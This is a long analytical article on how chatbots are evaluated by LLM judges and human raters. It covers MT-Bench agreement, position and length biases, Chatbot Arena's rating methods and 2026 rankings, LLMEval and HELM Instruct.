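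GPT-4 and the expert disagreed on about 457 of the 1,343 MT-Bench comparisons, but they picked opposite winners in only about 130 of these. In the rest, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. For a user who mainly wants to avoid a judge that prefers the wrong answer, one contradiction in ten comparisons is a good result.

The last column, which excludes ties, is much less useful for comparing judges. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 score 83% and 84% there, close to GPT-4's 87%. But Claude-v1's figure covers fewer than half of its comparisons, because many of its verdicts depended on the order of the answers and so counted as ties. With ties included, Claude-v1 trails GPT-4 by 11 points.

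A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other just by siding with the majority. Zheng and colleagues therefore also report how often a single expert agreed with the majority of experts, which they treat as the upper limit for any judge. Without ties, GPT-4's 85% is close to the limit of 90%, but with ties its 66% is well below the limit of 81%. GPT-4 was good at picking the winner when there was one, but much worse at recognising when people saw no difference.

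The mix of models also raised the agreement rate. GPT-4 agreed with the experts about 70% of the time when the models were evenly matched and nearly 100% of the time when they were very uneven. Five of the fifteen possible pairs included LLaMA-13B, which won at most 15.1% of its comparisons in any category. The experts could also skip up to five questions when they felt unsure, and were told to use the tie button sparingly. GPT-4's 80% agreement was therefore measured on a set of 2023 models that were mostly easy to rank, and it would probably have been lower for close rivals.

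GPT-4's pointwise ratings agreed with its pairwise verdicts on 97% of the comparisons without ties. The pointwise ratings produced more ties, as expected with a ten-point scale, but rarely a different winner. Zheng and colleagues therefore used the cheaper pointwise method for the published MT-Bench scores.

### Swapping the answers

To measure position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it stands, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice. This gave them 80 pairs of very similar answers. Each judge saw every pair in both orders:

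| Judge (2023) | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The prompt told the judges to avoid position bias, but this instruction evidently did not work. A shorter prompt without it gave almost the same consistency for GPT-4 (62.5%) and Claude-v1 (22.5%). Some of Claude-v1's bias was towards the name "Assistant A". When the researchers changed the names, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and it tended to favor the second answer instead.

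GPT-4 was a worse judge when asked for two scores in one prompt, as it was in the Vicuna test and for LLMZoo's performance ratio. Its consistency fell to 51.2%, and it favoured the first answer in 46.2% of cases. This is another reason to distrust the ratios from those projects.

The test was deliberately hard, because even people might not have been able to tell the answers in some pairs apart. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict 98.8% of the time whichever answer came first. It was also more consistent on maths and coding (86%) than on writing (42%) or the humanities (36%). Brocai and Becker found the same pattern with newer judges, whose position bias appeared mostly when the texts were nearly equal in difficulty.

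These figures are out of date, and the best recent judges do better. Han and Kim's five judge models all kept their verdict more often than GPT-4 had, though on ordinary pairs of answers rather than near-duplicates. Small models can still be as inconsistent as Claude-v1 was. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three models on 1,120 pairs of answers and found inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B.

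Whether a verdict holds when the two answers swap places depends on the material as well as the judge model. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judge models compare answers that contained advertising, on six dimensions. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts did not hold after the swap, and the rate was 24.4% for the most consistent judge. The judges did somewhat worse when the answers did not label the advertising.

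Other researchers instead measure a judge's net lean toward one position, which can be small even if swapping the answers often changes the verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports how far the share of wins for the answer shown first, over both orders, is from one half. On MT-Bench this was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The researchers had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which all reason before answering, would stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038.

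If we ignore ties, the net lean is half the difference between the last two columns of the 2023 table. It is about 0.125 for GPT-4, the same as for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 0.375 for Claude-v1. GPT-4 had the harder test, so if anything the comparison favors Gemini 2.5 Flash. A low net lean is not enough to show that a judge is reliable, because a judge that flipped a coin every time would score close to zero.

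The direction of the bias has also changed. In 2023 all three judges favoured the first answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined verdicts on summaries of news articles and found 908 cases in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second summary, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 order-dependent cases and a much weaker lean. An evaluator therefore can't correct for position bias by assuming that it favours the first answer.

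Running every comparison in both orders works whether the judge favours the first answer or the second. Han and Kim's study did this, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of its two best judges. The method doubles the number of judgements, though, and sometimes loses correct ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tried it on LLMBar, a benchmark built from tricky pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, because pairs judged correctly in only one order became ties. Swapping the order is still worthwhile for chatbot rankings, where close pairs are common and a tie does little harm.

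### A longer list with nothing new in it

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether judges prefer an answer just because it is longer. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the original ones. A list of five points became a list of ten that made every point twice. The judges then compared the padded answer with the original answer.

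GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. In one example, an answer about molecular biology explained both transcription and translation twice. Claude-v1 praised its greater depth, and GPT-4 pointed out the repetition. All three judges correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical, so the wrong choices were not random guesses.

With 23 answers, those percentages mean 21 failures for each of the weaker judges and 2 for GPT-4. The gap is too large to be luck, but GPT-4's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The padding was also crude, and a judge that detects a repeated list may still overrate an answer that is padded less obviously.

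A preference for formatting is one of these subtler biases. *Judging the Judges* tested five judge models on pairs of answers that differed in whether they used markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for people. Having the judges reason step by step reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

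Zheng and colleagues also looked for self-preference, but they had too little data to establish whether the judges favoured their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such tendency.

### How the arena collects votes

Chatbot Arena shows voters the two models' names only after they vote, and it gives them no list of qualities to consider. The experts who judged MT-Bench worked from almost the same instructions as GPT-4, which may have made their verdicts closer to GPT-4's. But arena voters agreed with GPT-4 about as often, so the shared instructions can't have mattered very much.

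The site's switch from Elo to Bradley–Terry ratings, later in 2023, also let it give each rating a margin of error. Chiang and colleagues describe a rule by which the site favours pairs of models where one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most, so that it doesn't collect thousands of votes on contests with an obvious winner.

Some votes now come from visitors who did not set out to compare models. Since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of its ordinary single-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). These votes have counted towards the ranking since May. They tend to come from longer and harder conversations, with more coding.

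They also revealed that people have a position bias of their own, in favour of the answer on the left. The site can hardly ask each visitor to vote again with the answers swapped, so it corrects the bias in the fit. In effect, the left-hand model gets a bonus $b$ in the formula for these votes:

$$P(\text{left beats right}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{right}} - R_{\text{left}} - b)/400}}$$

The computer estimates $b$, the advantage of being on the left, along with the ratings, so that a model doesn't get a higher rating for having been there. If visitors chose the left-hand answer 53% of the time when the models were equally good, $b$ would be about 21 points. A second correction adjusts for the advantage a model has when another model from the same company wrote the earlier part of the chat.

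Arena also filters out votes in which a chatbot revealed its identity, and since September 2025 it has removed votes from users whose voting looks statistically abnormal. When a company tests a model anonymously before release, the model's score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes come in after the launch.

Chatbot Arena moved to its own website, lmarena.ai, in September 2024, as LMSys' *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports, and later became a company, LMArena. According to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*, the company promised to remain neutral, and OpenAI and other developers had used the site to test models before release. In January 2026 LMArena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, as SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports. Later that month it shortened its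 name to Arena and moved to arena.ai. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million users a month and more than 82 million votes in total.

### The ranking in November 2026

Arena now has separate rankings for text, images, video, web development and other tasks. The text ranking of 22 November 2026 covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, lists the top ten with their margins of error. The words in brackets show how much each model was set to reason before answering.

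| Place | Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,315 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 |
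| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1503 ± 5 | 22,408 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led by 7 points, which is within its margin of error. Even its 26-point lead over the tenth-place model means it should win only about 54 of 100 comparisons against it. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other. A two-point lead corresponds to 50.3 wins in 100, and distinguishing that from an even match would take more than 100,000 direct comparisons.

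The margins depend mostly on the number of votes. Quadrupling the votes roughly halves the margin, so new models start with wide margins. Arena also publishes a range of places for each model. In a slightly earlier Arena snapshot, the leader was rated 1526 ± 10. Its interval overlapped those of the next two models but not that of the fourth, so its range was first to third. The ranges get much wider further down the ranking. For example, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in 24th place with 3,995 votes, had a range of 9th to 50th.

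The four models in places seven to ten are all Anthropic's. Opus 4.6 joined the ranking in February 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, yet they have the same rating. Fable 5.2 came first in the same week's web development ranking with 1824, 55 points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon in fourth place, so the equal ratings do not mean that Anthropic made no progress in those nine months. Everyday questions may no longer reveal the difference between models this strong, or visitors may be voting on something other than capability.

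Some of the chatbots from 2023 are still on the list, so readers can compare their MT-Bench scores with their current arena rankings. The GPT-3.5 entry is a later version than the one Zheng and colleagues tested.

| Model | MT-Bench score, 2023 | Place in the text ranking, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 8.99 | 307 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | 7.94 | 346 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.39 | 393 |
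| Vicuna-7B | 6.00 | 407 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.53 | 416 |
| LLaMA-13B | 2.61 | 426 |

GPT-4's grades and the public's votes put these models in the same order. But most of the models are far apart, so a much cruder test might have sorted them equally well. MT-Bench also has little room to score newer models higher than GPT-4, which was within about one point of the maximum in 2023 and now ranks below 306 other entries in the arena.

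## LLMEval: rating and comparing the same answers

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena use different questions, so a model could do better on one than on the other because of the questions rather than the use of scores or votes. Having judges apply both methods to the same answers removes this difference. LLMEval, a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, did this with 20 chatbots. It collected 243,337 judgements from 2,186 people and 57,511 from GPT-4.

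LLMEval had two rounds. In May 2023, twelve chatbots answered 453 questions that students had written in Chinese, ranging from poetry and role play to maths. This produced 5,436 answers and 29,898 pairs of answers to the same question. In June and July, 20 chatbots answered 480 questions from twelve academic subjects, but the judges only scored these answers and did not compare them in pairs. Only the first round, with its twelve models, can therefore be used to compare the two methods.

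### Five dimensions, three stars

Raters in the first round gave each answer one to three stars on five dimensions:

| Dimension | One star | Two stars | Three stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Completely wrong | Partly correct | Completely correct |
| Informativeness | Off topic, or lacks necessary information | Too little for a complete answer | Correct and sufficient |
| Fluency | Many grammar errors | Some grammar errors | Natural, fluent language |
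| Logical coherence | Confused, full of flaws | Some logical problems | Logically sound |
| Harmlessness | Unethical or objectionable | A few ethical flaws | Fully acceptable |

Unlike the prompts of LLMZoo and MT-Bench, this rubric describes every score. The dimensions overlap. An answer needs correct information to earn three stars for informativeness, so a factual error can lower its score on two dimensions. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the five dimension scores.

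Three people working on site rated each answer, and at least three other people compared each pair of answers. *How to Evaluate Large Language Models*, a summary on LLMEval's website, describes the raters as trained staff and the comparers as paid crowd workers and volunteers from the public. Each comparer gave one overall verdict per pair, choosing the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both bad".

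GPT-4 both rated and compared the answers. Its comparison prompt listed the five dimensions and told it to ignore the order of the answers, an instruction that had not worked for the MT-Bench judges. Zhang and colleagues do not mention repeating the comparisons in reverse order, and GPT-4 made 57,511 judgements, too few to cover every pair twice.

For factual, coding and maths questions, the judges also had a reference answer. In a side experiment, people who worked without one gave scores 9.79% higher on average, presumably because they missed errors.

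### Four rankings of twelve models

Average stars give one ranking of the models. Comparisons give another, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Since people and GPT-4 used both methods, there are four rankings:

| Model | Human stars | Human comparisons | GPT-4 stars | GPT-4 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Xunfei Xinghuo | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
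| Baichuan-7B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 5 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-7B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Tongyi Qianwen | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| New Bing | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| MOSS-16B | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Linly-ChatFlow-13B | 10= | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| ChatYuan-Large | 10= | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| MOSS-16B with plugins | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11 |

Zhang and colleagues report these rank correlations:

| Rankings compared | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
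|---|---|---|
| Human stars and human comparisons | 0.938 | 0.839 |
| GPT-4 stars and GPT-4 comparisons | 0.965 | 0.878 |
| Human stars and GPT-4 stars | 0.949 | 0.839 |
| Human comparisons and GPT-4 comparisons | 0.902 | 0.787 |

Both methods ranked the models in much the same order. Different people did the rating and the comparing, so the human figure of 0.938 is impressive given that it reflects disagreements between the two groups as well as between the methods. GPT-4, which did both the rating and the comparing, was slightly more consistent.

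Zhang and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 matches people better when it awards stars (correlation 0.949) than when it compares answers (0.902). That result depends on one model, ChatYuan-Large, which came eighth when people compared answers and last when GPT-4 did. Without it, the correlations would be 0.955 for stars and 0.964 for comparisons. The second round doesn't support the conclusion either. In its published rankings, human and GPT-4 stars correlate at about 0.91 over 20 models, and TigerBot-180B came 18th with people and 11th with GPT-4.

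The study does not report how often star ratings and direct comparisons agreed on the same pair of answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, measured this with answers from Alpaca-7B. They collected scores from 1 to 7, counted the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the winner, and checked the results against direct comparisons of the same answers. The two methods disagreed on 58% of pairs when people judged and 59.4% when GPT-3.5 did. Random verdicts would disagree on 67% of pairs if a win for the first answer, a win for the second and a tie were equally likely.

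The disagreement Bansal and colleagues found is compatible with a rank correlation of 0.938. All their answers came from one model, so many were close in quality, and they counted a tie under only one method as a disagreement. LLMEval, by contrast, averaged hundreds of judgements about models that were often far apart in quality.

Still, the choice of method can change the winner. Bansal and colleagues built two improved versions of Alpaca. Each picked the best of several drafts using a scoring model, which was trained on comparisons for the first version and on scores for the second. When people compared answers, the first version beat plain Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the second by 5.3. When people scored answers, the gains were 4 and 5 points. The one-point difference is tiny, but an evaluator who only collected scores would have seen no reason to prefer the first version.

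### Which dimensions separated the models

The table gives the lowest and highest average that any of the twelve models received on each dimension:

| Dimension | People, lowest to highest | Gap | GPT-4, lowest to highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 1.964–2.817 | 0.853 | 2.056–2.882 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy | 1.933–2.709 | 0.776 | 1.961–2.803 | 0.842 |
| Logical coherence | 2.247–2.832 | 0.585 | 2.195–2.901 | 0.706 |
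| Fluency | 2.408–2.870 | 0.462 | 2.851–3.000 | 0.149 |
| Harmlessness | 2.826–2.964 | 0.138 | 2.965–3.000 | 0.035 |

Informativeness and accuracy separated the models best, and harmlessness hardly separated them at all. With five equally weighted dimensions, the largest gap between models in human ratings for harmlessness changed the overall score by less than 0.03 stars. This does not prove that the models were safe, because requests for poems and summaries give a chatbot few chances to do harm. Zhang and colleagues dropped the dimension in the second round for a similar reason.

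People and GPT-4 scored fluency very differently, even though they used the same definitions. GPT-4's scores were clearly compressed, with ten of the twelve models averaging at least 2.95. Linly-ChatFlow averaged 2.93 from GPT-4 and 2.41 from people.

People may have noticed clumsy Chinese that GPT-4 missed. Or GPT-4 may have kept to the rubric, which is mostly about grammar, while people gave lower fluency scores to answers they disliked overall. The human scores give some support to the second explanation, since the top eight models for fluency are also the top eight overall, in the same order. But the rankings could also match because better models write more fluently.

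Changing the weights would have made little difference to the human ranking. Scoring on accuracy alone would have swapped the third and fourth models and put ChatYuan-Large last, with almost no other change. Separate scores are more useful when models have different strengths, and these models mostly had similar ones. The best model was ahead mainly in conversation, maths and reasoning.

### Long answers and draws

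Zhang and colleagues claim that GPT-4 is more biased towards long answers than people are. The first three columns of figures below show their evidence, from pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at least 100 or 300 characters. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Difference in length | Judge | Longer answer won | Draw | Shorter answer won | Longer answer won, draws left out |
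|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 characters or more | People | 46.4% | 43.4% | 10.2% | 82.0% |
| 100 characters or more | GPT-4 | 73.3% | 8.7% | 18.0% | 80.3% |
| 300 characters or more | People | 51.4% | 39.8% | 8.8% | 85.3% |
| 300 characters or more | GPT-4 | 78.8% | 7.6% | 13.6% | 85.2% |

When two answers differed in length by at least 300 characters, GPT-4 chose the longer one in 78.8% of cases and people did in 51.4%. The main difference is that people called a draw about five times as often. GPT-4 also chose the shorter answer more often than people did, which a stronger preference for length can't explain. When people did pick a winner, they chose the longer answer at the same rate as GPT-4.

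The claim is correct in one respect. If a draw counts as half a win, longer answers earned 83% of the points from GPT-4 and 71% from people, so a long-winded model gains more when GPT-4 is the judge. However, draws shrink all differences between models this way, including those unrelated to length.

It is unclear why people called so many draws. Some may have been undecided or in a hurry, and "both bad" presumably counted as a draw. The questions may also have made draws more likely. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that the difficulty and subjectivity of a question predict draws in arenas better than the closeness of the two models' ratings. For example, two models can both get an easy question right even if one is much better overall.

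The table also can't show whether anyone was biased, because the longer answers may have been better. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this problem by using human judgments as the standard. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had preferred the longer answer, and much less often with people who had preferred the shorter one. Their measure of this gap was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

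But a judge model can show such a gap even if it likes length no more than people do. Suppose a person and a judge model each choose the longer answer 66% of the time, independently of each other. The judge will agree with the person in 66% of cases where the person chose the longer answer and in 34% of cases where the person chose the shorter one, a gap of 0.32.

Tests that add length without adding quality, like the padded lists used with MT-Bench, avoid this problem. *Judging the Judges* reports such a test on newer judge models, using 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer more often by 44 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answer by 12 points. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer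 one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

*Reliability without Validity* seems to contradict this. It reports almost no correlation between answer length and verdict (below 0.011) for any of 21 judge models on MT-Bench, including the same Llama and Gemini models. These figures are suspiciously low, because even an unbiased judge's verdicts should correlate somewhat with length if longer answers tend to be better. They also come from a single comparison prompt. The controlled pairs are better evidence about padding, and they suggest that the bias toward longer answers now depends heavily on which model is the judge.

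### Elo ratings that would not settle

Zhang and colleagues also turned the human comparisons into Elo ratings, and found that the ranking still fluctuated after 100,000 comparisons. A few recent losses lowered GPT-4's rank despite its long record of wins. When they shuffled the order of the same 10,000 comparisons ten times, GPT-4 finished anywhere from first to third.

An approximation in their appendix explains why more votes did not help. Model A always gives better answers than model B, and a judge recognises this with probability $p$. With $K = 32$, A's rating then changes roughly as follows:

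$$R_{t+1} = 0.9264\,R_t + 32\,S_t + 94.6$$

$S_t$ is 1 if the judge is right and 0 otherwise. Because of the factor 0.9264, each verdict loses about 7% of its remaining influence with every later one, and only a tenth is left after 30 more verdicts. The rating therefore reflects the last few dozen verdicts, however many came before. Its variance settles at about $7211\,p(1-p)$ and does not shrink with more verdicts. If the judge is right 70% of the time, the standard deviation is 39 points.

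A smaller $K$ would make the ratings fluctuate less. With $K = 1$, the same approximation gives a standard deviation of about 7 points, but a new model would then need about 300 comparisons to get halfway to its proper rating.

Another remedy is to shuffle the votes many times and average the resulting ratings. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models in *Elo Uncovered*. When the better model won only slightly more than half the time, a single order gave unstable ratings, but averages over at least 100 orders were steady. When it won 60% or more, a single order worked well. But averaging can't correct an unlucky sample. A model that wins 51% of the time in the long run will lose more than half of a set of 1,000 comparisons about a quarter of the time.

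A fitted Bradley–Terry rating ignores the order of the comparisons, so all ten of LLMEval's shuffles would have produced the same ranking. Chatbot Arena at first averaged its Elo ratings over 1,000 shuffles. When it switched to Bradley–Terry, Chiang and colleagues found that the ranking hardly changed. The switch mainly improved the margins of error, which had been too wide.

Careless votes would still affect a Bradley–Terry rating by pulling the ratings together, and fitting the model doesn't identify which votes are unreliable. The many draws are less of a worry. In a simulation in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025), Bradley–Terry rankings kept a correlation of 0.8 even when draws made up as much as half of the results, though this depended on how close the models were and how many comparisons there were.

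Zhang and colleagues recommend simple points instead, as in the comparison rankings above. This works well for LLMEval because every model was compared with every other on the same questions. A Bradley–Terry fit would probably give the same order. Points would be misleading in a public arena, where some models face stronger opponents than others.

### Who counted as accurate

Zhang and colleagues recommend on-site star rating as the best human method. They report that on-site raters had an average accuracy of 0.892. GPT-4 reached 0.908 with star ratings but 0.688 with comparisons, and some members of the public had an accuracy of 0.

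This "accuracy" measures agreement with the group. The "true" score is the average of the judgements, including GPT-4's own, and a judgement counts as correct if it lies within one standard deviation of that average. A rater who alone spots a mistake therefore counts as inaccurate. The on-site raters knew they would lose part of their pay if they disagreed too much with the others.

The trained staff only gave stars, while the crowd workers and volunteers only made comparisons, so the study can't show whether the method or the people caused the difference. To separate the two, each group would have had to use both methods.

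The Fudan group's later work still scores answers, but no longer on the five dimensions. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests each model on 1,000 questions drawn at random from a private bank of about 220,000, most of them adapted from Chinese university exams. GPT-4o gives each answer a single score from 0 to 3, mainly for correctness but also for the explanation. The group then expresses each model's total as a percentage of the best model's, much like LLMZoo's performance ratio.

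GPT-4o's scores agreed with those of human experts at a kappa of 0.907, far higher than any judge achieved on Chatbot Arena votes in Han and Kim's study. Agreement is much easier when a question has a correct answer. Even so, the other two judge models, Doubao and Gemini, averaged only 0.40 to 0.49. All three still ranked the chatbots similarly (Spearman's rho of at least 0.847).

The chatbots have also improved a lot since 2023, when informativeness and accuracy set them apart most clearly. Of the 17 newer models that *LLMEval-Fair* examines most closely, 14 scored between 85 and 94 out of 100, which makes the best ones hard to tell apart. The group's newest benchmarks use more specific criteria. According to LLMEval's website, LLMEval-Med (2025) judges medical answers against checklists written by experts, and LLMEval-Logic (2026) uses logic problems whose answers a computer program has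 verified.

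## HELM Instruct: a separate rating for each quality

LLMEval collected ratings on five dimensions but ranked its models by the average. HELM Instruct, an evaluation from Stanford University, publishes a result for each dimension. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) argues that a test of chatbots should allow for many good answers, cover several qualities and use absolute scores. Older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, don't allow for many good answers. If a user asks for a weekend activity and the reference answer is about sports, a chatbot that suggests dinner with friends scores badly. Arenas avoid this problem, but each vote covers only one general quality, and the ratings are relative.

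### Two answers about gym shoes

A user asks how to get rid of the smell in gym shoes. One answer suggests, in 26 words, washing them with a mild detergent or using a deodorising spray. The other is more than ten times as long and gives seven tips, including using baking soda and leaving the shoes in the freezer overnight. As with the two answers about Mont Blanc, a vote for either would not show why the voter preferred it. Separate ratings could put the long answer ahead on completeness and the short one ahead on conciseness.

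This is a good argument against the votes that arenas collect, but comparisons can have several dimensions too. *Style Over Substance* proposes a separate Elo rating for each dimension. In its experiments, people and judge models compared answers with deliberate flaws, and answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Separate Elo ratings significantly improved the judge models' evaluations, especially on accuracy, but not those of crowd workers.

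Arena ratings are relative, so a set of poor models could have exactly the same ratings as a set of excellent ones, however many votes the arena collects. When the Stanford group wrote, GPT-4 had a Chatbot Arena rating of 1162, which put it above Vicuna-33B but did not show how often it invented facts or how much of a question it usually answered. An absolute score, such as an average of 4.5 out of 5 for completeness, at least seems to show how much room for improvement is left.

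HELM Instruct can't settle the question about invented facts either, since none of its five dimensions is accuracy.

### The design

The instructions come from seven sets. Six, including the Vicuna test, are from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares each chatbot's answers with those of a fixed model. The seventh is a collection of popular ChatGPT prompts on subjects such as health and marketing. The researchers used at most 100 instructions from each set. Four models answered them: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and Cohere's Command-Xlarge-Beta.

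The five dimensions are helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. For each one, an evaluator answers a separate multiple-choice question by choosing one of five written descriptions, which correspond to scores from 1 to 5.

Sixteen workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and a larger pool from the company Scale AI were paid to score the answers, and each group gave every answer two ratings. Two judge models, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, also scored the answers, including their own. The human raters received guidelines and graded examples along with the questions. The researchers left the guidelines and examples out of the judge models' prompts to save money, which may explain some of the disagreement between the human raters and the judge models.

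GPT-4 had the highest average in 10 of the 20 combinations of evaluator and dimension, and was strongest in helpfulness and completeness. Claude v1.3 came first for understandability and harmlessness, though often by a narrow margin.

Four models are too few to test whether such ratings agree with an arena ranking. They can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a random ranking has a one in 24 chance of matching the arena's exactly. It has a one in six chance of a Kendall's tau of at least 0.67, which means that at most one pair of neighbours is swapped. A useful test would need many models, including closely matched ones, which *The Progress Illusion* (2025) confirms are the hardest for judge models to rank.

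### Single answers and averages

Zhang, Mai and colleagues measured agreement between evaluators with Pearson's correlation. If two evaluators give answer $i$ the scores $x_i$ and $y_i$, and their average scores are $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation between two evaluators' scores is 1 if the scores rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated. On single answers, the correlations between pairs of evaluators ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the Mechanical Turk workers' scores and 0.56 with the Scale workers' scores. For Claude v1.3, the correlations were 0.50 with the Mechanical Turk workers and 0.48 with the Scale workers.

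When the researchers averaged the scores over each instruction set, GPT-4's correlations rose to 0.85 with the Mechanical Turk workers and 0.90 with the Scale workers. They conclude that GPT-4 is a decent substitute for people over hundreds of answers, but less reliable on any one of them. The Scale workers agreed with GPT-4 less than the Mechanical Turk workers did on single answers but more on averages, perhaps because their individual ratings contained more random error, which averaging reduces. The difference could also be chance, because seven sets and four models give only 28 averages per dimension.

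### How absolute is a 4?

The formula for $r$ subtracts each evaluator's own average, so a difference in strictness doesn't affect it. If one evaluator scores three answers 5, 4 and 3 and another scores them 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is a perfect 1. A correlation of 0.90 is therefore no evidence that a 4 from GPT-4 means the same as a 4 from a person.

In HELM Instruct, both judge models were stricter than people on helpfulness and conciseness, and more lenient on understandability. Zhang, Mai and colleagues write that the scores show how far a model is from perfect "according to the evaluator". With that qualification, the claim is correct but much weaker than the word "absolute" suggests.

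Describing each score in words and screening evaluators should both make their ratings more consistent with one another. To qualify, Mechanical Turk workers had to score within one point of the researchers on more than 85% of the ratings in a 17-example test. But a worker who always scored exactly one point lower than the researchers would have met that standard on every rating.

More recent judge models still differ widely in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve of them scored 977 Portuguese practice essays from 0 to 1000, using the official rubric of Brazil's national school exam. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. That 219-point gap between the two judges would be almost 0.9 of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Yet their correlations with the human scores were nearly the same, at 0.50 and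 0.53. On English essays, the averages of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 15% to 33%.

Updating a judge model can also change its strictness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 had. An evaluator who switched to Sonnet 4.6 without rescoring old answers would think chatbots had become worse.

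A sample of answers with human scores can correct part of this. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate each judge's average difference from people, then subtracted it from the judge's scores on other essays. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160. The correction removes general strictness but not disagreement about particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite had wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After the correction it wrongly failed only 10%, but it also wrongly passed 16%. The study used essays rather than chatbot answers, and its human scores came from practice websites rather than official examiners. Still, I see no reason why judges would agree with each other more about travel plans than about essays with an official rubric.

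Strictness does much less harm when the same evaluator scores every model, because it lowers all their scores by roughly the same amount. Comparing scores across dimensions is riskier. The models in HELM Instruct scored lowest on helpfulness and conciseness, but these are the dimensions where the judge models were stricter than people, and each dimension has its own worded options. A model that scores 4 for conciseness and 4.8 for understandability is therefore not necessarily worse at being concise than at being understandable.

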